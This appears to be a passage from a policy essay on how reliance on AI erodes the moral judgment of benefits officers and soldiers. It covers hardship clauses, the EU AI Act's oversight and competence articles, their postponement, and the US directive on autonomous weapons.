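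Making a chatbot ask questions is easy. *Brainrot* demonstrates this with a recipe request to the language model DeepSeek V3.2. By default the model gave a long answer, but with different instructions it first asked what the user wanted. It is unclear whether users would put up with this at work. A question can also give away the answer. For example, "Is there an explanation for this balance?" would send the officer straight to the letter.

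### Legal authority to make an exception

An officer who sees that a refusal is wrong needs the power to prevent it. German tax law lets officials set a lower tax, or waive one already due, if collecting it would be inequitable in the particular case. This power resembles Aristotle's idea of equity. The Dutch parliament added hardship provisions to its benefits law in 2020, after the childcare scandal showed the harm that could result without them.

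A hardship clause gives officers the authority to make exceptions. It may also help to preserve their skill, since they have little reason to look for exceptional cases if they can't act on them. But officers won't learn to recognise hardship from the clause alone. The American judges who regained their discretion in 2005 used it in very different ways, and some barely used it.

The clause also gives an unfair or prejudiced official more room to favour people, as the Boston housing staff did. An office can limit this by recording every exception with its reasons and letting colleagues read the records, which newcomers could also learn from. Officers also need to be able to use their authority in practice. If the software has no option for granting an exception, or if each one requires three signatures, they will probably stop trying.

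### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act has a whole article on human oversight. It applies to "high-risk" AI systems, which include those that help public authorities decide who is entitled to benefits. According to the official text, the European Commission's *Article 14*, companies that supply these systems must make it possible for the people overseeing them to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it
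- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- ignore or reverse its output, or decide not to use it at all
- stop it safely.

The article requires suppliers to make oversight possible, but doesn't require anyone to practise making decisions without the system. Only one provision calls for something like independent judgment. Before anyone acts on a match from certain systems that identify people remotely, for instance by their faces, at least two competent people must verify it separately. This requirement doesn't apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under the law.

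Article 26 of the Act comes closer to protecting skill. It requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A strict regulator could argue that an officer who has lost the ability to recognise exceptional cases is no longer competent, and that her employer must therefore keep her in practice. But the Act doesn't require employers to test whether overseers remain competent, and an employer could easily read "training" as a course on using the software.

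The European Union's AI Act originally required organisations to ensure that their staff had sufficient "AI literacy". The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, only requires them to take measures to support it, partly because the original duty burdened smaller companies. AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026) explains that organisations no longer have to guarantee that every individual reaches a certain level. This change matters less for moral skill than it might seem, because an officer can know a great deal about AI and still not see why a letter about a burnt kitchen changes the case.

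The rules on oversight also do not apply yet. The high-risk rules were due to start applying in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus postponed them. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for uses such as benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The rules were postponed partly because the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for the technical standards that companies would use to comply. By October 2026 they had published only one of these standards.

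The Act may not cover some of the systems most relevant to moral deskilling. Its preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, though such software can deprive officers of practice just as thoroughly as a neural network can. A program that refuses every applicant with more than £10,000 in the bank would probably fall outside the Act, as would Robodebt's averaging of annual income.

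### The American directive on autonomous weapons

The AI Act doesn't cover military AI. In the United States, the main policy on autonomous weapons is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In 2012 Wired summed this up as a promise that a human would always decide when a robot kills someone. Vallor pointed out, however, that the policy would expire after ten years and bound only American forces.

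The headline also overstated the directive. Ringquist and Thompson explain that people need not control the weapon manually as long as they keep authority over the terms of its use. A commander might decide where and for how long an armed drone may hunt for enemy radars, without seeing any of the targets. That takes judgment, possibly a lot of it, but it gives nobody practice at recognising that a particular target should be spared.

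The directive also requires regular training for operators, along with doctrine, usable controls and realistic testing. This is more than Article 14 requires. But the training covers how to use an autonomous weapon, and an army could provide all of it without ever asking an operator to decide alone whether to attack.

Both sets of rules therefore protect a person's presence and authority more than their skill. They could still help indirectly, because an officer with real authority and enough time will get some practice, and an employer that takes the competence requirement seriously may provide more. But Longo warns that principles such as human control tend to turn into checklists, and then into prompts on an operator's screen. An official who clicks to confirm that she has considered the machine's advice creates a record of oversight even if she hasn't considered it.

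### Why institutions may not act

Keeping officers in practice immediately slows an agency's decisions and perhaps leads to more mistakes. The benefits come later and are hard to see, because while the machine works, an office of deskilled officers produces the same decisions as an office of skilled ones, probably faster. The manager who cut the training budget may have left by the time the machine fails and the officers need the skills they have lost.

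Airline regulators had more obvious reasons to act. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France flight 447, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots stalled the aircraft and did not recover, and all 228 people on board died. Investigators published a detailed account of what the crew had done. When an officer wrongly refuses a claim, the mistake is harder to see, and usually nobody investigates it. Pilots also share the danger with their passengers, whereas an officer's mistakes harm other people.

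The companies that make AI have little reason to solve the problem for their customers. *Brainrot* argues that they have no apparent economic incentive to encourage people to rely less on their products, and that deskilling, unlike an offensive answer, is difficult to spot early. It reports a keyword search that found no papers about deskilling at leading AI conferences, but the search covered only titles and abstracts and may have missed work that described the problem differently. The companies have not ignored the problem entirely, since Anthropic's researchers ran the trial in which programmers learned less with AI. An employer could also ask and pay for a less helpful assistant for its trainees.

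Vallor expects little to change in the military until its leaders, teachers, officers and machine designers all agree that soldiers need a way to develop moral skill. Agencies might need less agreement if they could measure the loss of skill. Suppose 100 officers at an agency each decide 20 old exceptional cases a year without the computer, mixed in with their normal work. An individual's score would be too rough to use, because the difference between 16 right answers and 12 could easily be luck. But the agency would have 2,000 answers, enough to show a fall from 80% to 75% with reasonable confidence. The test would take each officer a day or two a year. If the agency published the results, a manager who let the skill decline would have to explain why, even if the machine had not yet failed.
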